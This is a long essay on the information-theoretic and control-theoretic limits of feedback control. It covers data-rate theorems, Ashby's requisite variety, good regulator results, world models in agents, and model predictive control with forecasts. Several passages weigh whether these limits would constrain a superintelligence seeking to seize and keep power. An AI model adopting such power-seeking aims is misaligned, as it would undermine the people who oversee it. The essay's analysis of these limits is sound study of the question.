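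These requirements are tiny for a stick or an aircraft. An instability that grows at rate p needs p/ln 2 bits per second, which is 4.5 for the metre-high weight, 14 for the 10 cm one and fewer than 9 for the X-29. Human eyes deliver far more than that, yet Stein says he cannot balance a very short stick. The difficulty in these cases is that the information arrives late. Kostina and colleagues' result also holds with a constant delay, so the delay does not raise the minimum number of messages, but the deviation grows while the message is on its way.

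Timing also matters when the channel is noisy, because the receiver may become sure of a bit only after it is too late to use it. Ordinary measures of capacity count these late bits, so *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* compares the sum of the logarithms with the channel's anytime capacity, which accounts for how quickly the receiver becomes sure of each bit.

### What a cleverer controller can change

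Bode's integral assumes a linear controller with a fixed rule, but a learning system may be nonlinear or change its rule. Fang and Zhu drop both assumptions in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* (2019). Their bound covers any controller that cannot use future information, including a neural network, and any system that takes at least one step to respond. The minimum error after correction depends only on how unpredictable the next disturbance is, given all the earlier ones. If the next disturbance is equally likely to be anywhere between −B and B, whatever came before, no controller can guarantee errors smaller than B. In *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), they show that if the system is linear and unstable, this minimum is multiplied by the product of the system's unstable growth factors, so fivefold growth makes it five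 times as large.

Intelligence can therefore help by finding patterns in past disturbances, which lowers the minimum until only the unpredictable part is left. It can also help by finding a control law that comes closer to the limits, as lead compensation did on the X-29, or one that puts the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are rare. But with the same stick, eyes and hands, more thought can't reduce the growth rate, the lag or the required number of bits.

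Faster actuators shorten the lag, and halving the lag reduces the minimum peak of |T| to its square root. For the 10 cm weight with a lag of 0.2 s, the peak falls from 7.2 to 2.7. A sensor with a tenth of the noise doesn't change the amplification, but the amplified noise is also a tenth as large. Stronger actuators widen the range of states from which the system can recover.

According to Åström, engineers can change delays by moving or adding sensors and actuators, but to change unstable poles they have to redesign the system. A stick four times as long, for example, falls half as fast. His cautionary example is a motorcycle with rear-wheel steering that the US Department of Transportation commissioned as a safer design. Nobody could ride it. Steering the rear wheel first moves the machine the wrong way, which makes its tendency to fall over harder to correct. Later, builders at the University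 of California, Santa Barbara, made a rear-steered bicycle that people can ride.

A superintelligence might be very good at such redesign, which is probably the best reason to think these limits would constrain it less than they constrain people. It would still need the time, materials and access to rebuild the system before having to control it.

### Chaotic systems and societies

For nonlinear systems, the bits required depend on the goal. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* explains that close to an equilibrium, the requirement again comes from the unstable growth factors. In *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, Kawan (2020) considers how to keep a certain kind of chaotic system inside a region further from equilibrium. He shows that the requirement is at least the system's total instability minus the instability that does not carry it out of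 the region. If an attractor (a set of states that nearby paths approach and stay near) already keeps the system inside, the controller may need no information. Kawan proves that his bound is exact for only two extreme cases, and in general the true requirement could be higher.

His theorem does not cover the population model, but the model illustrates the idea. Keeping the population between 0 and 1 takes no information, because the model does that by itself. Holding it at 0.744 takes about 0.93 bits per generation. A controller therefore needs information to deal with chaos only when its target is more specific than the system's natural behaviour.

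*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that holding a state near a point, keeping it in a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems, whereas similar methods handle all three in linear systems. For example, a controller that balances a stick near the vertical might be unable to pick it up from the floor. Keeping an uncertain system inside a region also requires information. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) gives a minimum data rate for this task that applies to every pairing of sensor code and controller.

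Two of the arguments apply to companies and governments almost unchanged. A regulator that receives n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ situations, so it can choose among at most 2ⁿ responses. This idea is close to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. And if a problem doubles every year, a government that takes two years to respond will face a problem four times as large, however good its advisers are.

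Otherwise, applying these results to societies and economies is mostly analogy. Nobody can list a society's unstable directions or measure their growth factors, and people change both when they react to a policy. An economy is not a linear loop with fixed rules, so Bode's integral does not prove that calming one market must unsettle another. In Kostina and colleagues' model, the random disturbances are independent of the controller's actions, but a rival can wait until the controller is slowest or has least force to spare.

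## How much must a controller know about what it controls?

A controller needs a suitable response and enough information to choose it. A driver whose steering has jammed will leave the road at the next bend even if they can see it coming. The data-rate theorem sets a minimum for the information, but it doesn't establish how many responses a controller needs, or whether it needs a world model, an internal representation that can predict what follows from an action.

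### Ashby's table

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) treats regulation as a game. One player represents the disturbances and picks a row in a table of letters. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the outcome is the letter where they cross.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator who wants outcome a can always get it by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, the regulator can still get a against disturbances 1 and 2, but disturbance 3 leads to b or c. With only α left, all three outcomes can occur, and the disturbance alone determines which one does.

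No letter appears twice in any column of this table, which means that a fixed response never cancels the difference between two disturbances. Under that condition, a regulator with c responses can turn at most c different disturbances into the same outcome. If there are r disturbances, at least r/c different outcomes remain, so nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three. Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety, and in logarithms it becomes a subtraction:

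V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Ashby's law of requisite variety is a mathematical fact about any table that matches disturbances and responses to outcomes, so no invention can get round it. The law gives only the minimum number of different responses a controller needs. A controller with more than that will still fail if none of its responses counteracts the disturbance it faces.

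Many systems absorb some disturbances without responding. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell makes most blows harmless, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch and parry each thrust. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short reference article, subtracts a further term K from the right-hand side to account for this buffering.

Counting treats rare and common disturbances alike. Ashby therefore restates the law in terms of entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits and takes probabilities into account. If nothing is buffered, the outcome E is at least as uncertain as the disturbance D would be to someone who knew only the response R:

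H(E) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).

The last term, the mutual information I, is the number of bits by which learning the response reduces uncertainty about the disturbance. With eight equally likely disturbances, H(D) is 3 bits. A regulator that picks among eight responses at random has an I of zero, so all 3 bits remain. A regulator that can detect only whether the disturbance is among the first four or the last four removes at most 1 bit. At least 2 bits remain, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely outcomes.

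### What a bit of feedback buys

Ashby's regulator sees each disturbance before it does any harm. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a system whose present state X is uncertain, and ask how much of that uncertainty a controller C can remove. They prove that

ΔH(closed loop) ≤ ΔH(best open loop) + I(X;C),

where ΔH is the reduction in entropy. The open-loop term is the largest reduction that any fixed action can achieve from any initial uncertainty. Each bit that the controller's action reflects about the state therefore buys at most one further bit of order.

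For example, suppose a coin lies on a table, heads or tails with equal probability, and the controller wants heads but may only turn the coin over or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't look, neither action removes any uncertainty. A controller that looks gains 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If the controller misreads the coin one time in ten, the mutual information between the reading and the coin is 0.53 bits. The coin then ends up tails one time in ten, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, equal to the mutual information.

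Now suppose the controller can swap the coin for one with two heads. This removes the whole bit of uncertainty without the controller having to observe the coin. Powerful actions can therefore replace information, which is why a controller that can't observe a system well may prefer to change the system rather than manage it.

Entropy measures only how predictable the result is. A coin that always lands tails has zero entropy even when the goal is heads, so the controller must also have a target state.

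### Can a government have enough variety?

Ashby applied his law to dictators and reckoned that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that only the future could test the claim. The claim is fair as a limit on what one man could respond to in person, but it is little help in judging the regime's control, because a dictator's officials can observe and act themselves.

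Only limited information can pass between a leader and those officials. Ashby illustrates this with an exercise in which a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a million bits of variety a day. Ten signallers each send him intelligence at 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits, or about 6% of the divisions' combined variety. His dictated orders carry 360,000 bits, so he can't respond to every manoeuvre.

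Another of Ashby's exercises supports the opposite conclusion. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second. That is only about 6.3 bits per second, but it is normally enough to keep the ship safe. The sea has far more variety, but the hull absorbs most of it. Similarly, a government may be able to control a society more complicated than itself. That depends on how much of the complexity affects the things the government is trying to control, and how much of that only the government can deal with.

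Suppose a ministry wants to keep a million homes warm. Each home may be too cold or not at any hour, so there could be up to a million bits to respond to, and the ministry can issue one of sixteen orders, which is 4 bits. It has several ways out:

- It can delegate, by putting a thermostat in every home, much as armies leave the method to subordinates. The responses then multiply with the number of homes, but the ministry has to trust or check whoever sets the dials.
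- It can simplify the target. If it aims only to prevent deaths from cold, most homes need no attention on most days, and it gives up on everybody's comfort.
- It can constrain the system, by requiring thick insulation so that a cold night makes little difference indoors. This takes money and compliance, and people who resist the rules become a new disturbance.

The law of requisite variety therefore protects against domination less than it may appear to. A ruler would need an enormous number of responses to impose a particular life on each citizen, but could stay in power with far fewer, especially after banning most forms of opposition.

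### Regulating by trial and error

A regulator with enough variety in its responses still needs a way to choose among them. A thermostat chooses by measuring the error, which limits how well it can regulate. Ashby compares two water baths exposed to the same disturbances. The better-regulated bath has a temperature record so flat that nobody could tell from it when the room was hot or cold. A regulator that measures only the bath's temperature has the same difficulty, because it can detect a disturbance only after some of it has reached the bath. To prevent any deviation, it would have to measure the weather outside and predict its effect. People do both, shivering when their temperature drops and also when they see something that will make them cold.

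Some regulators need no prediction. Ashby's homeostat, a machine with coupled magnets, takes new settings from a table of random numbers whenever its state is unacceptable and keeps its settings once the state is acceptable. It needs only a signal that distinguishes acceptable states from unacceptable ones, and no information about why a setting works.

Controlling a system by trial and error, without knowing how it works, can take many attempts. Ashby asks how long it takes to find one card in a pack of 52. Someone who turns the cards over in order needs 26.5 attempts on average, and someone who returns each card and reshuffles needs 52. Twenty on-off switches have over a million combinations, so finding the single correct setting takes about half a million attempts on average, even in an orderly search. Richer feedback greatly reduces that number. If each flip of a switch makes the result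 noticeably better or worse, twenty attempts are enough.

Trial and error also requires that failures are survivable, that a setting which worked keeps working, and that there is enough time to search, which there isn't when a stick is falling.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks defended control without models, arguing that the world is its own best model. He thought a robot that can look again at any moment doesn't need to store a description of its surroundings. Many machines fit this view. In one of Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, and the vehicle turns towards a lamp though nothing in it looks like a model of lamps.

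### Must a good regulator be a model?

Roger Conant and Ashby had claimed the opposite in 1970, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They define a good regulator as one that minimizes the entropy of the outcome. Suppose a regulator does not always respond to a given disturbance in the same way. If the responses lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. If they lead to the same outcome, it needs only one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives each disturbance one fixed response, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model.

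In Ashby's table, the "model" would be the list that pairs 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Nobody could use that list to predict anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the mapping could even give the same response to every state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. John Baez and John Wentworth had made similar criticisms in blog posts.

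Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. They consider joint states, each of which pairs a state of the controller with a state of its environment. They call a controller good if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the system never leaves once inside. For each controller state, an observer can list the environment states paired with it in that set and treat the list as the controller's belief.

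Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one with it off, and the thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C. While the heater is on, the room is at 19 or 20 at the start of each minute, so the observer attributes the belief "19 or 20" to the thermostat. After a minute of heating, this becomes "20 or 21". If the sensor then reads 21, the heater goes off, and the belief attributed to the thermostat with the heater off is "20 or 21". If it reads 20, the heater stays on and the belief is again "19 or 20". Either way, the new belief includes the true temperature but is vaguer than the evidence allows.

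Virgo and colleagues prove that a controller keeps the system within such a set exactly when the beliefs read off from the set stay consistent with each action and sensor reading. The proof covers deterministic systems in discrete time, and it accommodates Braitenberg's vehicles by allowing the model to be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has a single state and one unchanging belief, that the door is in one of the positions where it will stay open.

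This preserves the slogan but removes most of its force. The beliefs are an observer's redescription of the set that the controller maintains. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model.

A stricter result is the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. A controller for a linear system must contain a copy of the process that generates a class of disturbances if it is to cancel them perfectly and keep doing so when the system differs slightly from its specification. It needs an oscillator to cancel a steady oscillation, and a term that accumulates past error to cancel a constant draught. The conventional controller for the EXL-50U tokamak needed such a term in simulation. A simple on-off thermostat doesn't have one, and the temperature it controls cycles around the target indefinitely.

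Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, tries to measure how much a regulator knows, without assuming linearity or perfect control. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A well-regulated room produces a monotonous temperature record, which a short program can print. Ruffini's gap Δ is the complexity of the record with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on. M is the number of bits that knowing the regulator's program would save in describing the world. If shorter programs are more probable in advance, the probability of any particular combination of world and regulator, given the regulated record, is at most

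C·2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this limit, and Ruffini infers that a regulator with a large gap probably shares a lot of information with the world.

That inference is doubtful, because the information a regulator shares with a system can't exceed what the regulator contains. Suppose a machine prints a million random bits unless someone holds down a mute switch, and a regulator does nothing but hold it down. The gap is about a million bits, yet the regulator contains almost no information about the machine. Like the tortoise, it succeeds by blocking disturbances, which doesn't require information about them. Ruffini's formula makes this combination very improbable because it conditions only on the silent output, and a machine containing a million random bits is an unlikely explanation of silence. But an observer who has also seen the machine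 run with the switch up knows that such a machine is there.

### The model in an agent's choices

All these results concern regulators with one task. Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know if it can pursue many goals, including multi-stage ones. They assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. The agent follows a deterministic policy. For every goal with up to n stages, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

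Their proof is a procedure for working out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot stands before a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an experimenter who doesn't know this figure can give the robot any goal. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Offer the robot an either-or goal. It can raise its left hand and then push the closed door ten times, with the door opening at most k times. Or it can raise its right hand and then do the same, with the door opening more than k times.
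2. Note which hand it raises. The pushes are the same either way, so the choice shows which result is more likely.
3. Repeat with larger values of k until the robot switches from right to left.

A perfect robot raises its right hand at k = 6, because the probability of seven or more openings is 65%. At k = 7 it raises its left, because the probability of seven or fewer is 62%. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65, and more pushes would give a closer estimate. By repeating this for each state, action and result, the experimenter gets the full transition model without looking inside the robot.

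For a transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the limit on the error is 0.075 for goals with 101 stages and 0.0075 for goals with 10,001. Even an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate on the longer goals must have the probability right to within about 0.022. But if P is 0.001, the limit for 101 stages and a 10% failure rate is 0.0047, nearly five times P, so an agent can be competent at many goals and know almost nothing about a rare disaster.

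Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only goals to be achieved in the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants, but not how likely. It will make the same choice whether two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Even an optimal policy therefore puts no limits on any of the probabilities.

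They tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals built from up to 50 repeated attempts, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour. It provides no independent evidence that agents built without an explicit model acquire one, because these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned.

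The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities, but it doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it acts. It also doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly see, and nearly all real environments are like this. The procedure uses the robot's first move, before it has touched the door. A robot that could practise before being judged would not need to know the probabilities in advance.

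Richens and colleagues conclude that if nobody can learn an accurate model of a domain, no agent can guarantee good performance on long, multi-stage goals there at the first attempt. The agent would have to learn as it went, and the speed at which the world responds would limit how fast it could learn. This should give pause to both sides of the argument about superintelligence.

### One step ahead

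The model that the experimenter recovers from the robot covers one step, giving the probabilities of the next state for each action. In the theorem's idealized environment, anyone could chain these one-step predictions into a long forecast. In a chaotic system, small errors would soon make that forecast useless, but a controller that takes a new reading at every step only has to predict one step ahead, as the controller in the population model did.

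A controller can therefore steer without a long forecast, but it still needs to know what its actions do next. How much it needs to know depends on the task. A thermostat's designer has to know that heaters warm rooms, and an agent with only immediate goals has to rank its actions. An agent that must achieve any of a wide range of multi-step goals without practice needs accurate probabilities for all but rare transitions. Seizing and keeping power in a changing world is much more like this last task than like running a thermostat.

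## How far ahead must someone who can adjust be able to see?

The controllers of the ribbon and the logistic population needed to plan only one step ahead, because a single push could undo the latest deviation. A driver heading for a wall has to look further ahead, because one touch of the brake won't stop the car. Engineers handle such cases with model predictive control (MPC), which makes a new plan at every step, looking some way ahead, and carries out only the start of each plan. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) mentions its use in robots, energy systems and data-centre cooling.

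### Plan ahead, act once, plan again

MPC repeats a short cycle:

1. Measure the present state.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over the next N steps.
3. Carry out the first action.
4. Discard the other actions, measure again, and plan the next N steps from the new state.

The discarded actions still matter, because the planner chose the first action as the start of a sequence that works as a whole. By the time the second action is due, the planner can base it on a newer measurement. Some robots carry out several actions from each plan before measuring again, so they run open loop in between.

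The length of time a plan covers, its horizon, is the number of steps, N, multiplied by the length of each step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) distinguishes a receding horizon, which always ends the same distance ahead, from a shrinking one, which suits a task with a fixed deadline. For example, a pilot who must land in ten minutes plans ten minutes ahead, and a minute later plans nine minutes ahead. According to the text, the horizon should be long enough to cover the important consequences of the first action.

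### How a short horizon leads to a dead end

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling towards a wall at its top speed of 30 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs six seconds and 90 m to stop. Its planner looks only two seconds ahead and picks the fastest plan in which the car doesn't hit anything in that time.

In two seconds of full braking the car covers 50 m. While the wall is further away than that, the planner can find a two-second plan that avoids it, so the car keeps going at full speed. At 50 m the car brakes as hard as it can, and two seconds later it hits the wall at 20 m/s. Measuring more often would not have helped, because the planner had an accurate position and model all along.

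A six-second horizon would solve the problem. So would a terminal constraint, which is a condition on the state at the end of each plan. If d is the remaining distance to the wall and v is the speed, the car can still stop when

v²/10 ≤ d.

A planner that only accepts plans ending in such a state starts to brake at 90 m, even if it looks just a tenth of a second ahead. Each acceptable plan then guarantees that another will exist at the next step, a property engineers call recursive feasibility. The simplest terminal constraint, or rule about how a plan must end, requires every plan to end at rest at the target. Requiring every plan for the car to end at a standstill would be safe but needlessly slow, because a car that must be able to stop within a two-second plan can't go faster than 10 m/s.

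### A value function is compressed foresight

A terminal cost is a softer version of the same idea. It adds a charge for the state in which the plan ends. Consider a dive boat that has to stay above a wreck. If it is x metres off, the engine moves it by u over the next minute and the current moves it by a random distance w, so its next position is

x′ = x + u + w.

Suppose the penalty for each minute is x² + u², where x² penalizes being off the mark and u² penalizes using fuel. A planner that looks one minute ahead, with no terminal cost (a penalty on the boat's final position), never starts the engine, and the boat drifts away. This is because fuel is penalized now, while the benefit of a better position comes only after the plan has ended.

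The right terminal cost is P·x², where P is the total cost of being one metre off if the boat acts well for ever after and the current stops pushing it. Being one metre off costs 1 in the first minute. The best correction then leaves a further cost of P/(1 + P), from the fuel and the remaining error together, so

P = 1 + P/(1 + P),

which gives P ≈ 1.618. With this terminal cost, the one-minute planner always corrects 61.8% of the boat's error. Yu and colleagues prove that this is the best possible policy if the pushes are independent and average zero. If the planner also has exact forecasts of the next k pushes, a plan of k steps with the same terminal cost is again the best that any method can do with that information.

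P·x² is an example of a value function, which assigns to every state the total future cost of starting there and acting well. It contains only what the planner needs to compare one position with another, whereas a forecast of the boat's path would have to include every push of the current.

This is still long-range knowledge. Somebody had to work out the boat's costs over an endless future to get 1.618, and consider the whole six-second stop to get v²/10. In reinforcement learning, a program can estimate a value function from how things turned out after many earlier visits to similar states. Chess engines such as Stockfish can rarely search to the end of the game, so they search a number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach. Inaccurate scores lead to poor moves. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that an arbitrary terminal cost is not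 a correct model of the long term.

A controller can do worse with a poor summary of the future than with no information about it. *Reference Condensation for Model Predictive Control with Preview* (2026) simulates a controller that follows a target which suddenly jumps, and condenses the upcoming target values into one. When the summary weighted each value by its effect on the control actions, the controller performed as well as it did with the full preview at every horizon. A plain average worked well at 20 steps, with an error score of 0.29. At 100 steps the score was 1.56, worse than with no preview, because the average mixed the jump with the many steady values after it.

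The claim that money, energy and allies are useful in almost any future is also a rough value function. An agent that accepts it can plan over a short horizon and prefer plans that end with more resources, much as a beginner at chess counts pieces. The agent doesn't have to foresee what the resources will be for. This works only if the claim is true of the agent's own situation, and deciding whether it is requires a judgement about the long run.

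### How quickly preview loses its value

Yu and colleagues give a formula for a controller's average cost when it has a good value function and exact forecasts of the next k disturbances. The formula shows how much a longer preview helps. The table gives results for the dive boat and for a system in which deviations grow fivefold at each step, as on the pinball table. Costs are in multiples of the variance of the disturbances.

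| Pushes forecast exactly | Dive boat | Fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.451 | 0.041 |
| All | 0.447 | 0.040 |

Three forecasts bring the boat to within 1% of the cost with perfect foresight, and the unstable system to within about 3%. Forecasts are useful no further ahead in the unstable system, even though its errors grow faster. Each extra forecast cuts the remaining gap by a factor of about 7 for the boat and 27 for the unstable system. The first forecasts are extremely valuable in the unstable system because the effect of an early push grows too, so by acting one step earlier the controller can cancel a disturbance with a push a fifth as large. Von Neumann hoped to control the weather with similarly small, early pushes. Such control relies on an exact model and exact forecasts.

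Disturbances far in the future matter little now because the controller will have later chances to respond to them. The boat's current action affects its position a few minutes later, but further corrections soon erase the effect. The useful horizon therefore depends on how long the effects of an action last, and hardly at all on the task's length. Yu and colleagues show that a preview proportional to the logarithm of the task's length is enough to keep the total regret below a fixed limit. For the boat, a task a thousand times as long needs about four more minutes of preview.

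The same rates hold when an adversary chooses the disturbances. If an adversary could push the boat up to a metre each minute, knowing one push in advance would reduce the worst-case average penalty to 1, and knowing more pushes in advance would not reduce it further.

This weakens Barak and Edelman's argument that AI's advantage shrinks over long horizons. Even if nobody can predict well at long range, as they argue, a controller in systems like these loses little as a result. But by the same numbers, better prediction also helps little. A superintelligence that could see ten pushes ahead would have almost no advantage over a human pilot who could see three.

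### What the guarantees assume

The boat's rules never change. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*, proved a similar result for systems whose rules and costs vary over time. Over T steps with a preview of k steps, the regret is at most of the order of

λᵏ·T,

where λ is a constant below 1. Their proof first shows that changing a disturbance at one time alters the best decision at another time by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the gap between them. They assume that:

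- the controller has exact forecasts of the disturbances, costs and rules within its preview;
- the system is linear, and the controller can steer it from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps;
- costs are smooth and bowl-shaped, with no cliffs;
- disturbances are bounded, but there are no limits on the state or on the controller's force;
- the preview is longer than a certain minimum.

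The car violates these assumptions because its brakes are limited and the penalty jumps when it hits the wall. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases like this, where a short horizon is fatal.

A λ close to 1 also makes the guarantee weak. In Lin and colleagues' formula, λ depends on how many steps the controller needs to reach any state, and on how steeply the cost of steering between states can curve compared with the cost of acting. If that ratio is 100 and the controller can reach any state in one step, λ is 0.87, and 16 more steps of preview cut the bound to a tenth. If the controller needs three steps at the same ratio, λ is 0.97, and the same reduction takes about 81 more steps. These are upper bounds, so a particular system may do much better.

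*Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to forecasts with errors, as real forecasts have, and to nonlinear systems with constraints. Its bound on the error of each action gives less weight to a mistake in the forecast for a distant step than to the same mistake about the next step, which suits forecasts that become less accurate further ahead. In a linear system without constraints, the regret bound holds however wrong the forecasts of disturbances are, although it gets larger as they get worse. Errors about the costs or the system's rules must be small. The nonlinear result also requires small errors, along with extra assumptions about the constraints near the best path.

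*Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Nguyen, 2025) tried these ideas in simulations of 20 to 200 steps, with horizons of 10%, 50% or 100% of the run. When only the disturbance forecasts were wrong, regret grew more slowly than the length of the run at every horizon. When all the data contained errors, this held only if the errors were small enough and the horizon long enough. With the shortest horizon, regret also rose sharply in runs of 60 to 120 steps. Nguyen suspects this was due to the terminal cost, which matched the next target state and ignored where the target was going afterwards. The simulations used one starting state and one set of disturbances, so they illustrate the theory but don't test its worst-case claims.

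Other recent simulations also find that the benefit of preview levels off. *Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers* (2026), which designs controllers for the worst case, finds that regret falls rapidly towards zero as the preview gets longer. In *Reference Condensation for Model Predictive Control with Preview*, the benefit levels off at about 20 steps, or two seconds, when the preview covers the whole coming jump. A five-step preview doesn't include the jump until just before it happens, and helps little.

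*Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that the planning horizon made even less difference. Its simulated government replanned its restrictions using horizons of 7 to 70 days, and the total cost over 149 days varied by less than 0.15%, with the lowest at 35 days. But the simulation began at the peak of the crisis, when even a one-week forecast showed that hospitals were about to come under pressure. The government imposed the same immediate suppression at every horizon, and the horizon affected only when it reopened. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a longer horizon would have prevented the crisis.

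### A firm that pays to change course

The economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a military weather forecaster during the Second World War. He recalled that when statisticians found the month-ahead forecasts no better than chance, the forecasters asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, argue that planners often make the general's mistake, assuming that because the distant future is uncertain, they need forecasts of it. Their model can describe a firm that chooses its output X in each period. The ideal output θ changes from period to period for reasons outside the firm's control. In each period the firm loses

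½(Xₙ₊₁ − θₙ)² + ½α(Xₙ₊₁ − Xₙ)².

The first term is the cost of producing the wrong amount, and the second is the cost of changing output. Changes are more expensive when the adjustment cost α is higher. Because the change is squared, one change of ten units costs ten times as much as ten changes of one unit, so a firm does better if it starts to adjust early. Millner and Heyen chose this form knowing that it favours long-range forecasts. The firm also discounts the future, so a loss one period later counts only β times as much.

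In every period the firm gets a new forecast of every future θ. The precision of a forecast (one divided by the variance of its error) is τ₁ for one period ahead, τ₂ for two, and so on. When the firm combines forecasts, their precisions add. So when it chooses its output for a period that was originally three periods away, it has combined an initial belief of precision λ₃ with forecasts made three, two and one periods before, for a total precision of λ₃ + τ₃ + τ₂ + τ₁.

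The best policy is a weighted average of the firm's present output and the ideal outputs it expects:

Xₙ₊₁ = a·Xₙ + Σ bₜ·μₜ, with bₜ = (a/α)·(aβ)ᵗ.

Here μₜ is the ideal output that the firm expects t periods from now, and the sum starts at t = 0, the present period. The weight on present output is

a = [1 + α(1 + β) − √((1 + α(1 + β))² − 4α²β)] / (2αβ).

For α = 3 and β = 0.95, the square root is √(6.85² − 34.2) ≈ 3.57, so a ≈ (6.85 − 3.57)/5.7 ≈ 0.58. The firm's present output gets 58% of the weight, and the ideal output for the present period gets 19%. Each later period's ideal gets 0.55 times the weight of the one before. The ideal ten periods ahead has about 0.2% of the weight of the present one, and the first five periods account for 95% of the weight on ideal outputs.

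Suppose the firm produces 100 units, which is ideal for now, and learns that the ideal will double to 200 and stay there. If the change happens immediately, the firm raises its output to 142 in the first period. If the change is three periods away, the firm raises its output to 107, and if it is ten periods away, to 100.1. Even a perfect forecast of a change ten periods away would therefore have almost no effect on what the firm produces now.

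An α of 3 is already high, and a firm with that value adjusts sluggishly. Millner and Heyen's 2018 draft states that such a firm follows less than 10% of the variability in its ideal output. Their policy implies that it follows about 15% of the variance, if the ideal outputs are independent and the firm knows them all in advance.

### Two ways to value a forecast

Millner and Heyen first carry out a naive analysis. They ask how much a small amount of accuracy would be worth at each distance if the firm had no other forecasts. Compared with a forecast one period ahead, a forecast m periods ahead is worth

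(β/φ)ᵐ⁻¹ · [1 − (a²β)ᵐ] / (1 − a²β).

φ describes how quickly the firm's initial knowledge fades with distance, so a lower φ means a more uncertain long run. The last factor rises with m because an earlier warning improves more of the decisions made before the event. If φ is below β, uncertainty grows faster than discounting reduces its importance, and the value of a forecast rises without limit as distance increases. With α = 3, β = 0.95 and φ = 0.9, a forecast ten periods ahead is worth 2.4 times as much as one a single period ahead, and a forecast a hundred periods ahead is worth about 300 times as much.

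This analysis leaves out later forecasts of the same event. If the firm will have a good forecast next year, a good forecast now adds less. To account for this, Millner and Heyen give the firm a fixed budget of precision to divide among forecasts at all distances, and calculate the best division numerically. Most of the budget goes to forecasts one to four periods ahead. Very little goes to forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment is extremely expensive, whether φ is above or below β.

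The size of this effect depends partly on when the model starts. One-period forecasts help from the first period onwards, but ten-period forecasts can't help with anything that happens in the first nine. A firm that had received ten-period forecasts for years would already have one for tomorrow, and would have no reason to prefer getting the same information later. On the other hand, the model understates the effect because its budget counts precision equally at every distance, whereas in practice it is usually much harder to be precise about the distant future.

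Their formula for the firm's expected losses can also be used to compare forecast horizons without assuming a budget. Suppose the firm is equally uncertain about every future period, and then gets perfect forecasts of its ideal output for the next m periods only. A share (aβ)²ᵐ of the loss from uncertainty remains. With α = 3, the first forecast removes 70% of the loss, the first two remove 91% and the first three 97%. With α = 100, the first removes only 23%, and it takes ten to remove 93%. As with the boat, the useful horizon depends on how long today's choice constrains later ones, so a firm that can barely adjust its output needs forecasts that reach much further ahead.

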